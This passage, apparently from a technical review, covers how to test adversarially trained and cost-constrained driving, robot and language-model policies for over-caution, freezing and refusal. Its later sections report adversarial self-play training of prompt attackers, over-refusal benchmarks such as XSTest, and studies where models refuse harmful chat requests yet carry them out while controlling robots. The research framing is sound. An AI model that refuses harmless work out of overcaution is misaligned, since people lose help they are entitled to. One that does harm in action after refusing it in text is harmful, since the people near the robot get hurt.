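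A cost budget avoids the need to choose k. Suppose the crash rate over the whole mix may be at most 25%. The replay policy meets this limit when up to 22% of scenarios contain an attack, and the rule-based policy meets it when up to 64% do. Below 22%, both policies are within budget and the replay policy completes more of the route, so the rule-based policy is over-conservative. Between 22% and 64%, only the rule-based policy meets the limit. If the comparison also includes the closed-loop policy, the rule-based policy is over-conservative at every share of attacks at which it meets the budget, because the closed-loop policy dominates it in both kinds of traffic.

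The SafeBench results have a similar threshold. Xu and colleagues trained four policies on ordinary simulated traffic and gave each an overall score between 0 and 1. PPO scored 0.819 on ordinary scenarios and 0.622 on dangerous ones, while SAC, another standard algorithm, scored 0.833 and 0.497. PPO therefore has the higher average score once dangerous scenarios make up more than about 10% of the mix. The gap of 0.014 in ordinary traffic is weak evidence for the trade-off between ordinary and dangerous driving that Xu and colleagues see in such results.

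### Three degrees of holding out

Almost every paper tests on held-out scenarios, but some of these tests are much harder than others. *SEAL* (Stoler, Navarro and colleagues, 2025) includes every kind of test in the table below. It compares policies trained with its own attack generator, also called SEAL, to policies trained with two other generators, CAT and GOOSE.

| New in the test | Still shared with training | Example |
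|---|---|---|
| Scenes | Dataset and attack generator | A CAT-trained policy faces CAT's attacks on unseen scenes |
| Attack generator | Dataset, and sometimes parts of the generator | A CAT-trained policy faces GOOSE's attacks |
| Kind of event | Often the dataset | A CAT-trained policy faces near misses found in recorded traffic |

Testing on new scenes shows whether the policy has memorised particular roads and cars, but not whether it has learned patterns specific to one generator, such as an attacker that never backs off.

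Attacks from another generator test this if the two generators are really different. SEAL and CAT use the same pretrained motion predictor to propose paths for the attacker, but differ in how they choose among those paths and in whether the attacker can then react. GOOSE instead fits a curve to the attacker's recorded path and bends it by moving the curve's control points. GOOSE's attacks are therefore a more independent test of a CAT-trained policy than SEAL's.

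Real events don't come from a generator, so they test whether training against artificial attackers helps a policy handle dangers that people cause. Stoler and colleagues built such a test from 100 recorded scenes, but their training and test scenes came from the same Waymo dataset. Scenes from another dataset would also test the policy on roads and driving habits absent from its training data.

### Mining near misses with SafeShift

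Dangerous moments are hard to find in recorded traffic, partly because good drivers prevent them. If a driver brakes early for a car that is about to merge, the recording shows only two cars passing at a comfortable distance. *SafeShift* (Stoler, Navarro and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to find these scenes, which the SEAL test used.

The method first scores each recorded path as it happened. Some measures concern one road user, such as speed, acceleration and departure from the speed limit. Others concern a pair, such as the time to collision, which is how long the two would take to collide if neither changed speed or direction. SafeShift inverts measures for which a small value means danger, takes the highest value that each one reaches during the scene, and adds them up with fixed weights. The score of road user i is then

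score(i) = individual(i) + Σⱼ pair(i, j),

where the sum runs over all other road users j.

The second pass computes the score again as if the driver were distracted, extending their path along the lane at constant speed while everyone else stays on their recorded paths. The driver who braked early would now hit the merging car, so the score is high. Each road user gets the higher of their two scores. The scene's score combines these, with more weight on road users close to those that the dataset marks for prediction, and adjusts for how crowded the scene is.

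Stoler and colleagues scored about 170,000 Waymo scenes this way and held out the top-scoring 20%. They measured collisions per path, averaged over vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. For the recorded paths, the rate was 0.017 in the held-out scenes and 0.005 in a validation sample of the rest. For paths predicted by MTR, a leading motion predictor, the rates were 0.100 and 0.044. With a random split, MTR's rates were almost equal, at 0.061 and 0.062.

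The distracted driver contributed less to this result than one might expect. MTR's collision rate was 127% higher in the held-out scenes with the full method, and 115% higher with scores from the recordings alone. The experiment tested motion predictors, which forecast where road users will go, and showed that they make more dangerous errors on the mined scenes. Those scenes are probably harder to drive through as well, but that needs a separate test.

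For a scenario mix, mining has an advantage over generators because the weight of the mined scenes is known. The top fifth of a dataset has a weight of 0.2 within that dataset. Weighting the recorded collisions this way gives 0.8 × 0.005 + 0.2 × 0.017 = 0.0074, close to the 0.008 and 0.009 that a random split produced. The 0.2 weight doesn't apply to the SEAL test, because its 100 scenes come from those in which Waymo had labelled two road users as interacting, and both had to score in the top fifth.

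### Giving every policy the same test

Testing each policy against its own set of attacks, as in the CAT test, measures how well the policy withstands attacks tailored to it. The resulting crash rates are a poor basis for comparing policies, because a difference may come from the driving or from the attacks.

A separate experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which CAT attacked a simple rule-based driver, suggests how large the effect can be. When CAT had data from one earlier run of the driver in a scene, 71% of its attacks succeeded, compared with 86% when it had data from five. A policy whose behaviour varies from run to run may therefore face easier attacks than a predictable one, even if it drives no better.

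A fixed set of attacks solves this, but someone still has to choose which policy to generate the attacks against. *FREA* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2024) trained each attacker against one of two simulated drivers, Expert or PlanT, and then tested it on both. With an attacker trained by PPO, changing the training partner changed the crash rates by 10 to 19 percentage points. For example, Expert crashed in 36% of runs at one town's junctions when the attacker had trained against Expert, and in 26% when it had trained against PlanT. A fair test set would therefore contain equal numbers of attacks generated against each policy in the comparison, and every policy would face all of them.

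Filtering can bring the problem back. SafeBench selected its scenarios using the same four policies that appear in its main results table. A fifth policy tested later might look safer than it is, because the scenarios were selected for the failures of the other four.

### Replayed and reactive traffic

Log-replay has a flaw that affects cautious policies. If the policy slows down where the recorded human driver kept moving, the car behind will hit its car.

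Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ReactSim-Bench*, collected 2,636 scenarios in which the tested car departs from its recorded path in a physically feasible way. In 937 of them, it mainly changes its timing, for example by slowing down or stopping. When the surrounding traffic replayed its recorded motion, at least one vehicle collided with the tested car in 83% of the scenarios. The researchers had selected scenarios for conflict, so the natural rate is lower. But they kept only conflicts that the other drivers could reasonably have avoided, so attentive drivers would mostly prevent these collisions.

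The same problem may appear in the CAT experiments. On unmodified recordings with no attacker, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a rule-based driver that adjusts its speed to the vehicle ahead, crashed in 34% of scenes, although a car that repeated the human's path never crashed. IDM probably caused some of these crashes, and others probably happened because the surrounding traffic could not react. In a similar case in SEAL, a CAT-trained car hesitates during a merge and a vehicle on a fixed path hits it from behind. A human driver might have braked, so the crash is weak evidence that hesitating there is dangerous.

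Reactive traffic fixes this but introduces other errors. Usually, IDM drives the other cars. In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out that IDM reacts only to the vehicle in front and handles junctions badly. They ran one motion planner in several kinds of simulated traffic. Its collision rate was 2.33% among IDM cars, 1.53% in log-replay and 1.45% among cars whose behaviour a model had learned from data. Reactive traffic is therefore not necessarily safer for the tested car. Even in the learned traffic, only the vehicles that interact most with the tested car react to it, and the rest replay their logs.

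Replayed and reactive traffic err in different directions when the tested policy is timid. Replayed cars run into it, making caution look dangerous, while reactive cars that yield too readily brake for it every time and hide the problems it causes. Running both gives a rough range for the crash rate. Recording who was at fault in each collision also helps. ReactSim-Bench does this for the simulated vehicles, using the vehicle's position and heading at first contact, and a tester could use the same rule to count rear-end crashes by replayed cars separately.

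### Setting aside unsolvable scenarios

A crash that no policy could have avoided doesn't measure caution. Including unsolvable scenarios also makes the relative difference between policies look smaller. In the CAT experiment, the replay policy crashed in 43% of attacks and the closed-loop policy in 28%, a ratio of about 1.5. If 20% of the attacks had been unsolvable for any policy, the rates on the rest would have been 29% and 10%, a ratio of almost 3.

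The simplest way to check that a scenario is solvable is to find one driver who gets through it safely. In mined scenes, the human driver usually did. In the SEAL test, replaying the human's path succeeded in 97% of the near-miss scenes. For generated attacks, a tester can run many different policies and call a scenario solvable if any of them completes the route safely. The policy must complete the route because a car that never moves may avoid a crash that no moving car could. If every policy fails, a better one might still succeed, so the tester also needs some way to estimate whether the scenario is solvable.

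FREA estimates it from data. Let h(s) be a function that is positive when another vehicle is within 0.1 metres of the tested car in state s, and negative otherwise. The feasibility value of a state is

V(s) = min over policies of [max over time of h].

A state s is feasible if V(s) is zero or less, which means at least one policy can keep the car clear of others from that state on. Chen and colleagues train a neural network on 300,000 recorded interactions to predict V. The attacker earns its reward for pressing the tested car only while that car stays in feasible states. When the car leaves the feasible states or is about to, training pushes the attacker to restore feasibility.

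At the junctions of one simulated town, Expert crashed in 5% of runs against FREA's attacker and in 37.5% against an attacker trained without the feasibility limit. A milder attacker could also explain the lower crash rate, but FREA still produced more near misses than ordinary traffic. In the runs that ended in a crash, the two cars were on average 6.3 metres apart when, by the network's estimate, the crash became unavoidable, compared with 10.6 metres without the limit. The distance comparison is less independent because the same network guided FREA's attacker. Chen and colleagues report that the estimated feasible region changes with the training settings, which they attribute to limited data.

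FREA's estimated boundary depends on the two drivers that produced its data, because the network has little basis for evaluating a manoeuvre that neither of them tried. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) object in *ScenePilot* that the boundary depends on a particular driver, but this applies only to the estimate, since V is defined by the best of all policies.

ScenePilot instead calculates feasibility from physics, starting with braking distances. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second follows one travelling at 10, and both can brake at 8 metres per second squared. If both brake fully at once, the rear car needs 20²/16 = 25 metres to stop and the front car needs 10²/16 = 6.25, so the gap must be at least 18.75 metres. If the gap is shorter, the method also counts how far the rear car could move sideways before impact. It then expresses any remaining shortfall, lengthwise and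 sideways, as a fraction of the required distance, combines the two fractions, and subtracts the result from 1. If the score is negative, ScenePilot treats the crash as unavoidable by any braking or steering. A separate network learns to predict how likely the tested driver is to crash, and the generator searches for scenes where a crash is physically avoidable but that driver is still likely to crash.

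This score needs no driving data, but it can rate an unavoidable crash as avoidable. It assumes instant reactions and considers only the tested car and one attacker, so it may treat an occupied lane as an escape route. For head-on encounters, the required distance assumes that both vehicles brake, so the score can also be wrong when the attacker keeps coming.

Each method can be wrong, so it is best to report the scenarios in three groups. Scenarios that some driver completed are solvable, and the comparison should rely mainly on these. Scenarios that no driver completed and that have a negative physics score are very likely unsolvable. The rest are undecided, and if there are many of them, the results under attack can support only weak conclusions about caution. This grouping does not show whether training only on solvable scenarios makes a policy less cautious.

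### Measuring realism

A solvable attack can still be one that no human driver would carry out. Testers commonly check for this by collecting a quantity such as acceleration from many simulated vehicles and many real ones, then measuring how far apart the two histograms are.

The Wasserstein distance is the average distance by which one would have to move the values in one histogram to turn it into the other. For a single quantity x, with cumulative distributions F and G, it is

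W = ∫ |F(x) − G(x)| dx.

If real drivers always braked at 2 metres per second squared and simulated ones at 3, the Wasserstein distance between the two histograms would be 1. If the simulated ones braked at 6, it would be 4. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Peng and colleagues use for times to collision, would be the same in both cases. It compares each histogram with the average of the two, so when the histograms don't overlap, it doesn't depend on how far apart they are. This makes the Wasserstein distance more useful for spotting extreme manoeuvres.

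Stoler and colleagues compared each attacker with the recorded behaviour of the same vehicle, averaging the Wasserstein distances for turning rate, acceleration and leaving the road. The average was 0.108 for SEAL's attackers, 0.167 for CAT's and 0.401 for GOOSE's. Unmodified recordings scored 0.056 when replayed in the simulator, so part of every figure comes from the simulation. The distances for turning rate were almost identical across generators, so the ranking reflects differences in acceleration and leaving the road.

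Such measures leave out context, so a vehicle that brakes hard at a green light and one that brakes hard for a child add the same value to the histogram. Orderly traffic can also be unrealistic. In the tests by Peng and colleagues, the IDM cars never left the road and rarely hit each other, but by the Jensen–Shannon measure, the distribution of their times to collision was about four times as far from the recorded one as the learned traffic's was. A low distance shows only that an attacker moves much as people do, not how often people drive at others that way, so even the most realistic attacks need a frequency weight from another source.

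## Testing for policies that do not move, hesitate or refuse

A policy can score well on a realistic scenario mix and still do nothing in some of the scenarios. Suppose that roundabouts make up 2% of the mix, and that a car stops before every roundabout and never enters. The car is useless to someone with a roundabout on the way to work, but if it drives normally everywhere else, it loses only about 2% of its reward, which is within the noise of most driving experiments. Its average cost falls slightly, because it no longer risks crashing in roundabouts.

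A policy that never moves earns a low average reward, but one that freezes only in some places can have the same average as a policy that drives a little slowly and earns 2% less in every scenario. To find the policy that freezes in some places, testers need to measure inaction directly.

### Measures of inaction

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| No-progress share | Share of episodes in which the policy does less than a small, fixed part of the task, such as 1% of the route |
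| Time to first movement | Time until the vehicle or robot arm has moved a set distance |
| Timeout share | Share of episodes that reach the time limit without success or a collision |
| Freezing frequency | Share of time steps at zero speed |
| Clear-path stops | Stops of more than a few seconds while a safe way forward exists, per hour |
| Braking without a hazard | Hard braking with nothing in or approaching the vehicle's path, per kilometre |
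| Harmless refusals | Share of harmless, feasible tasks that the policy declines, in words or by not acting |

Testers need to choose the thresholds carefully. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) sorts each episode of a robot-arm task by whether the robot completes a task, touches something without completing a task, moves its arm at least 5 cm without touching anything, or does none of these, which the paper calls a non-start. The 5 cm threshold separates drift from reaching well, because an arm that is holding still drifts by a few millimetres at most, and reaching an object takes tens of centimetres. With these categories, a tester can tell a robot that tries and fails from one that never tries, whereas a success rate counts both as failures.

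Time to first movement is undefined in an episode where the policy never moves. Leaving those episodes out would make a policy that often freezes look quick. A better summary is the median over all episodes, with episodes without movement ranked as the longest times, reported together with their share of the total.

In a simulator, the tester can check clear-path stops directly by saving the state in which the policy stopped, handing control to another policy, and observing whether it finishes safely. One safe finish is weak evidence that the stop was unnecessary, because the second policy may have been lucky and the first may have had good reason for caution, such as a parked van that could hide a child. Repeating the handover many times, with hidden hazards at a realistic frequency, gives the expected cost of going ahead, which the tester can compare with the budget. The same check works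 for braking without a hazard.

### The do-nothing policy as a reference point

Every plot of reward against cost should include the do-nothing policy. It needs no training, and some published policies earn less reward and incur higher cost than it does.

*SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) compares its algorithm with ten others on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks that extends the Safety Gym benchmark of Ray and colleagues. The tests used a cost budget of zero and no adversary. In the task below, a small robot must reach a goal while avoiding hazards. The first four rows are averages over five training runs, and the last row gives the score a motionless robot should get.

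| Policy | Reward | Cost | Episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 42 | 47% |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% |
| C-TRPO | −2.5 | 8.7 | 88% |
| Do-nothing | about 0 | about 0 | about 100% |

The last row follows from the task's rules. The robot earns reward by moving toward the goal and loses it by moving away, according to *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025). *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) assigns costs for entering hazardous areas and for touching or displacing objects. A motionless robot avoids nearly all of these costs, except in tasks where a moving object can run into it.

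CPO and C-TRPO therefore moved away from the goal overall, and standing still would have been safer and earned more reward. Neither met the cost budget of zero, but both would have passed a cost-only test with the limit of 25 that is common on these tasks.

Wagner and colleagues trace the problem to the recovery phase that CPO and C-TRPO enter when a policy exceeds its cost budget. In this phase, each update reduces cost as fast as possible and ignores reward. Under a zero budget, a small amount of cost is enough to trigger it. On a related task, most of the two algorithms' updates were at right angles to the direction that increases reward, or pointed away from it. Methods that adjust a penalty weight have another problem under a zero budget, because cost can't fall below zero and so the weight can rise but never fall.

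The do-nothing policy's reward isn't always zero. The usual version of the Hopper task, in which a one-legged robot hops forward, gives one point for every step the robot stays upright. If Wagner and colleagues kept this bonus, a robot that balanced on the spot for 1,000 steps would score about 1,000, more than SB-TRPO (860) or CPO (880). With its motors off, the robot would fall over and score almost nothing, so "doing nothing" has to mean balancing here. For a car on a motorway, it has to mean braking to a stop.

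*HASARD*, whose tasks are set in the video game Doom, reports a nearly exact example of the do-nothing policy, again without an adversary. In one task, the agent collects health items and avoids poison. On the easiest level, a method with a fixed penalty on cost earned a reward of 28.2 at a cost of 6.75. On the two harder levels, its reward was 0.01 both times, at costs of 0.03 and 0.02, so it picked up almost no health items or poison. Another method, P3O, earned 14.3 at a cost of 4.19 on the hardest level, so a useful policy with moderate cost was possible.

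Maps of where the agent goes can show when such caution sets in. For a third method, PPOPID, they show an agent that first explores at random, then collects greedily, then restricts its movements to reduce its cost, and finally learns to collect safely. Stopping training during the third stage would leave an overly cautious policy. Training on the easier levels first raised PPOPID's reward on the hardest level from 6.65 to 18.82, while its cost rose from 3.89 to 4.90. Much of the earlier caution therefore came from the difficulty of learning the task, which an adversary could easily make worse.

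### Reading outcomes that form two groups

A histogram of episode rewards can often distinguish a policy that is slightly slow everywhere from one that sometimes freezes, even when their average rewards are similar. The slow policy has a single peak, a little below that of its ordinarily trained counterpart, while the freezing policy has one peak near the normal reward and another near the reward for doing nothing. The tester should draw a separate histogram for each kind of scenario, because a mix of easy and hard scenarios can also produce two peaks.

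The next step is to check what the ordinary policy did in the scenarios where the tested policy froze. Suppose there are 30 of these, and the ordinary policy finished 24 safely and crashed in 6. The tested policy may have had no way to tell the 24 from the 6, so the 24 can't simply be counted as needless freezing. Going ahead in all 30 led to a crash 20% of the time, which may well be too often. If the ordinary policy had finished all 30 safely, the freezing would look much harder to justify.

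Training runs can also split into two groups. On the Hopper task, the share of episodes that TRPO-Lagrangian completed without a violation averaged 0.6 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.5. For numbers between 0 and 1 with mean m, the standard deviation can't be much larger than √(m(1 − m)), which is about 0.49 here. The shares were therefore close to 0 or 1, probably with three runs almost always safe and two almost never safe. Reward can split in the same way if some runs learn the task and others learn to stand still. Papers should show each run because the average may not describe any of them.

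### Robots that freeze in crowds

In 2010, long before adversarial training became common, Trautman and Krause described this kind of failure as the "freezing robot problem". A planner predicts where each pedestrian might go and looks for a path that avoids all those positions. In a dense crowd, the possible positions cover every path, so the robot stops. Trautman and Krause argued that better predictions of each person would not solve this, because the planner would still not account for people making room for one another and for the robot. A planner that assumes nobody will give way has much in common with a policy trained against drivers who never yield, although the freezing robot problem involves no adversary.

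*Beyond Omakase* (2025), a study of guide robots for blind people, defines the problem as stopping unnecessarily when navigable paths exist, and calls it an ongoing challenge. *Look Further* (2026) attributes it to conservative policies.

*HiCrowd* (2026) measures how often a robot freezes under a learned policy trained on pedestrian data, without an adversary. It reports collisions and timeouts as separate kinds of failure. In one of its tests, simulated pedestrians react to the robot, which matters because a robot has more reason to stop when the people around it never give way.

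Freezing frequency alone is hard to interpret. A robot that pauses for a tenth of every trip and one that freezes permanently at the start of every tenth trip can both score 10%, but only the second times out. A robot that creeps back and forth without making progress can score zero. The measure also counts sensible waiting, so it is most useful for comparing two policies in the same crowds.

The test crowds should include some denser than any in training, because a robot that moves well at the density it trained on may freeze when a few more people arrive. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) points out that many demonstrations in dense crowds report neither controlled densities nor tests beyond the training range.

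### How driving benchmarks score a stationary car

Driving benchmarks include progress in the score to avoid rewarding inaction. nuPlan, a benchmark based on recorded driving, scores a scene zero if the car covers less than 20% of the distance the human driver covered, however safely the car behaves.

*NAVSIM* (2024) adapts nuPlan's score to short scenes but is gentler on stationary cars. *S2Planner* (2026) gives the formula for version 1.1:

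score = NC × DAC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 C) / 12.

NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, and DAC is 1 if it stays on the drivable area. EP is progress, TTC is 1 if the car keeps a safe time to collision, and C is comfort. A car that starts at rest and stays there normally gets 1 on every term except EP, so it scores 7/12, or about 0.58. Version 2, as *SimWAM* (2026) describes it, adds terms for traffic lights, driving direction, lane keeping and a second kind of comfort. Progress makes up 5/16 of the weight instead of 5/12, so the same car scores 11/16, or about 0.69.

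An otherwise perfect driver outscores a stationary car unless the driver causes a crash in more than 42% of scenes in version 1, or 31% in version 2. But the stationary car's version 2 score of 0.69 can look respectable in a table, so a tester should print that car's score next to the others.

NAVSIM's weights also imply a value for k, the trade-off between progress and crashes in the CAT calculation. In version 1.1, an otherwise perfect driver loses the whole score for a crash and 5/12 of it for zero progress, so k is 12/5 = 2.4. In version 2, k is 16/5 = 3.2, which favours cautious planners more. These values don't transfer directly to the CAT calculation, because NAVSIM measures progress against what a reference planner could safely achieve in the scene, not against the whole route.

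To allow for justified waiting, both versions of NAVSIM do not penalise low progress when the reference planner could safely have advanced less than 5 metres. Version 2 also gives full marks on any term for which the human driver scored zero, so a planner loses no points for waiting where the human waited.

NAVSIM can't detect long hesitation because each scene lasts four seconds in replayed traffic, and the planner submits one path at the start. A car that waits three seconds and then goes would look much like one that never goes. A harder subset of version 2 adds a second stage with reactive traffic. According to *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), most planners do well on avoiding collisions and staying on the road, but differ more in progress and time to collision. The progress term is therefore more useful than the combined score for detecting over-caution.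 These scores apply to any planner, whether or not it trained against an adversary.

### Instruction-following robots trained under a cost budget

A vision-language-action policy takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained such a policy under a cost budget. They started with a policy that had learned from demonstrations and trained it further with reinforcement learning in simulated homes with hazards such as narrow corners, fragile objects and stoves. They compared it with FLaRe, which trains for the task alone, and with a version of FLaRe that subtracts a fixed penalty for each violation. The budget was 20% of the level at which FLaRe's cost had settled.

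| Training | Finding an object: success | Cost | Fetching an object: success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeVLA | 86.5% | 1.9 | 63.7% | 8.1 |
| FLaRe | 82.2% | 12.4 | 60.5% | 43.4 |
| FLaRe with a fixed penalty | 75.0% | 4.8 | 45.0% | 18.2 |

The averages show no over-caution in SafeVLA, which outperforms both alternatives, but the fixed penalty reduced success at fetching by 15.5 points. SafeVLA was trained without a learned adversary. The maximisation in what the paper calls "min-max" training is over the weight on cost, and the hazards come from generated scenes that don't adapt to the policy.

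Another test shows why a policy's cost should be compared with that of a robot that does nothing. Zhang and colleagues gave the policies tasks with unfamiliar goals and instructions, and all of them had success rates close to zero. SafeVLA had an average cost of 2.2, compared with 71.7 for FLaRe. A motionless robot would have matched SafeVLA's success and probably had a lower cost. The SafeVLA robot typically explored for a while and then often mostly stopped moving. Stopping is sensible when the task is impossible, but it would be a fault on a hard task that the robot could finish. SafeVLA failed 36% of the fetching tasks, and the success and cost figures don't show how many of those failures were early stops.

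*SafeDojo* (2026) provides some evidence of a problem on long tasks. It applied SafeVLA's method to a robot arm working among obstacles. Averaged over four groups of tasks, the resulting policy succeeded as often as PPO trained on reward alone (54%) and finished more tasks without a collision (45% against 40%). On the group with the longest tasks, however, it succeeded in 38% of episodes against PPO's 49%, and its episodes averaged 525 steps against 461. Collision-free success there was almost the same (31% against 31.5%), so 10.5 points of the 11-point drop were successes with a collision, which the policy did not replace with safe ones. The extra steps could come from slow movement or from more timeouts, and distinguishing these would require a separate count of timeouts.

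*SafeDojo* also tested AEGIS, a filter that corrects a trained policy's actions when they bring the arm too close to an obstacle. The filter lowered average success from 52% to 32%. It also lowered collision-free success from 39% to 28.5%, so on these tasks the policy did better without it even when collisions counted as failures.

*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) counts an episode as successful only if the robot reaches its goal without any violation. On SafeVLA's navigation task, a method called VisionCBF had the lowest cost, 1.22, but succeeded in only 24% of episodes. The paper's own method had a slightly higher cost, 1.44, and a success rate of 68%, which is 44 percentage points higher. Even a policy trained without any safety constraint had more violation-free successes than VisionCBF, at 45% of episodes.

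Tayal and Nambi's method optimizes for reward in states it predicts are safe and only for safety elsewhere. When they replaced its graded danger signal with a plain record of collisions, success on a tabletop reaching task fell from 45% to 25% and cost fell from 3.5 to 1.2. They think the plain record starts the safety mode too early, which keeps the robot out of places where it could work safely. On the fetching task, however, success was higher with the plain record (60% against 49%).

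None of these tables separates robots that failed while trying from robots that stopped. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, report three figures that come closer: the success rate, the share of episodes without a violation, and the share of successes that were unsafe, counted among all episodes. From these,

safe failures = violation-free episodes − (successes − unsafe successes).

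Inaction counts as a safe failure, in which the policy doesn't complete the task but breaks no safety rule. A low share of unsafe successes can reflect frequent failure rather than caution. On a set of tabletop tasks, OpenVLA-7B had the lowest share of unsafe successes among 18 policies, at 10.8% of episodes. It broke a safety rule in 22.6% of episodes, so 11.8% were unsafe failures. Another policy succeeded 24.8 percentage points more often, so OpenVLA-7B must have failed in at least 24.8% of episodes, and at least 13% were safe failures. The policy may not have moved in some of these.

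SafeVLA, ShieldVLA and SafeDojo were all trained without a learned adversary, so their results don't show whether an adversary makes such robots freeze or refuse. There seem to be no published figures on non-starts, time to first movement or refusals for policies trained with both an adversary and a cost budget. The closest case is Liu and colleagues' drone, whose reward and cost are consistent with barely moving but can't confirm it. A direct test would train SafeVLA with and without an adversary, under the same budget, and sort its episodes on solvable tasks into the categories used by Jang and colleagues.

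### Refusals in words and in movement

A robot can learn to decline some tasks without declining others. *HazardArena* (2026) trained a real robot arm on safe tasks, with and without added examples of refusal. The added examples cut the completion of hazardous tasks from 39.6% to 0.4%, while success on safe tasks stayed about the same (46.0% without them, 47.4% with them). Jang and colleagues trained three copies of a policy to hold still when the instruction was empty or meaningless. On normal instructions, the three copies succeeded in 95.0%, 91.5% and 94.0% of episodes, compared with 92.5% for a policy without this training. Both experiments used demonstrations, with no adversary and no cost budget, so they show that selective refusal is possible but not that adversarial training produces it.

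*HazardArena* also warns that a robot that rarely completes hazardous tasks isn't necessarily refusing them, because it may start a task and drop the object. Similarly, on harmless tasks, a tester who counts every failure as a refusal will make a clumsy robot seem more cautious than it is.

Refusals in text don't reliably predict refusals in action. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) gave language models harmful tasks, first as text requests and then while they controlled a robot. Pooled over models, they refused 73% to 84% of the text requests but only 18% to 25% of the tasks when controlling the robot. A model may also refuse many harmless requests in chat but carry them out as a robot controller, or the reverse, so it has to be tested in the form in which people will use it.

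### Language models trained against adversarial prompts

For a language model, the do-nothing policy is to refuse every request. This policy never produces anything harmful, so it would rank first on a test with only harmful requests. Researchers therefore also test on harmless requests that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) trains an attacker to write prompts that draw out harmful answers while a defender learns to resist them. It tests for unnecessary refusals with XSTest, a set of 250 hand-written harmless prompts and 200 similar ones that a model should refuse. A model that has learned to react to alarming words instead of recognising harm will refuse both kinds. The paper also uses 600 toxic prompts to check that a low refusal rate doesn't come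 from answering everything.

XSTest has limits as a test of adversarial training. Each prompt counts for 0.4 percentage points, so a rise in refusals from 4% to 6% is a difference of five prompts. The prompts may also have become too easy for current models, and a score near zero would then be little evidence of how a model handles harder cases. Over-caution is most likely on harmless requests that resemble the attacks used in training. If the attacker often presented its requests as fiction, for example, the test should include ordinary requests for crime stories.

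*Self-ReSET* (2026), a method that trains models to recover when their reasoning turns unsafe, is also tested on XSTest, as well as on mathematics problems, which can reveal a general loss of ability. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to reduce over-refusal directly. This kind of training usually combines safety and helpfulness in a reward instead of setting a cost budget, so its results can't supply the missing evidence on constrained policies.

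Comparisons across models can also hide a trade-off. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models on harmful instructions and matching harmless ones. On average, the models refused 11.9% of the harmless instructions, and the worst refused 57%. Across all 72 models, carrying out harmful instructions was not significantly correlated with refusing harmless ones (−0.10). However, the correlation was −0.89 among the seven Claude models and −0.82 among the seven Gemini models, so the safer models in each family tended to refuse more harmless instructions. These are small samples, and the models differ in many ways besides their safety training. Comparing an adversarially trained model with the same model without that training would avoid most of these other differences.

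## Choosing baselines and sample sizes for the comparison

Comparing the same policy trained with and without an adversary measures the adversary's total effect, which can have several causes. Disturbances of any kind add variety to training, and any extra pressure to reduce safety cost makes a policy more cautious. A tester needs further baselines to separate these effects from the effect of choosing the worst disturbances.

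| Baseline | What comparing the adversarially trained policy with it shows |
|---|---|
| Ordinary: same algorithm and budget, no adversary | The adversary's total effect |
| Random: same algorithm and budget, with disturbances of the same kind and size drawn at random | Whether picking the worst disturbances does more than add variety |
| Tight: same algorithm, lower budget, no adversary | Whether the policy is cautious in the right places |
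| Do-nothing | How much of the task the policy does at all |

The random baseline should differ from adversarial training only in how the disturbances are chosen. For CAT, it would send the attacking vehicle down one of the 32 candidate paths at random. Zhang and colleagues did not train a policy this way, so we can't tell from their results how much of the gain came from picking the most dangerous path.

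Random disturbances can be a strong baseline. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) report in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* that, in simple environments, training an agent on random levels works about as well as using methods that select its levels, but that random training falls behind in complex environments. The selection methods also tend to work best when some of the training levels are still random. These findings concern only reward, not safety cost.

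The do-nothing policy marks the bottom of the scale. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) also suggests marking the top with an oracle, a policy with information that the tested policy lacks. At the junction, the oracle's input could include which traffic is hostile.

### The tighter-budget baseline

At the junction, ordinary training with a budget of 0.0025 gives a policy that crosses a quarter of the time, the same rate as adversarial training with a budget of 0.05. Using an adversary is therefore justified only if it makes the policy cautious where there is danger without changing its behavior elsewhere.

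Suppose that half the traffic is hostile and that the policy can recognise it. The adversarially trained policy then holds back only in hostile traffic and, as before, earns 6.25 at a cost of 0.03. A policy trained under a tight budget in ordinary traffic was never trained in hostile traffic, so it may well treat both kinds alike. To keep to the same cost, it could then cross only 29% of the time and would earn 2.9, less than half as much as the adversarially trained policy.

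A theorem by Liu and colleagues suggests how tight the budget should be. If a policy meets its budget when it isn't attacked, then its expected cost when an attacker falsifies its observations is at most the budget plus a term that grows with the size of the attack and with how sharply the policy reacts to changes in its observations. Lowering the budget by that term would guarantee safety under attack without training against an adversary, but the term is usually too large to subtract. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a cost of at most 1 per step, the total discounted cost can't exceed 100. Even if the attack can shift the policy's action probabilities by only 0.001 at each step, the term is about 28.

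The tester trains the baseline at several lower budgets and picks the version whose cost on validation scenes is closest to that of the adversarially trained policy. The choice should depend on cost alone, since picking the version with the best reward would favour the baseline. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) follows a similar procedure for filters that correct a cruise-control policy's actions. It fixed in advance how closely two filters' levels of intervention had to match, and used separate trials for development and testing. Of 48 pairings, 40 met the criteria. It kept the other eight in the records but excluded them from the comparison.

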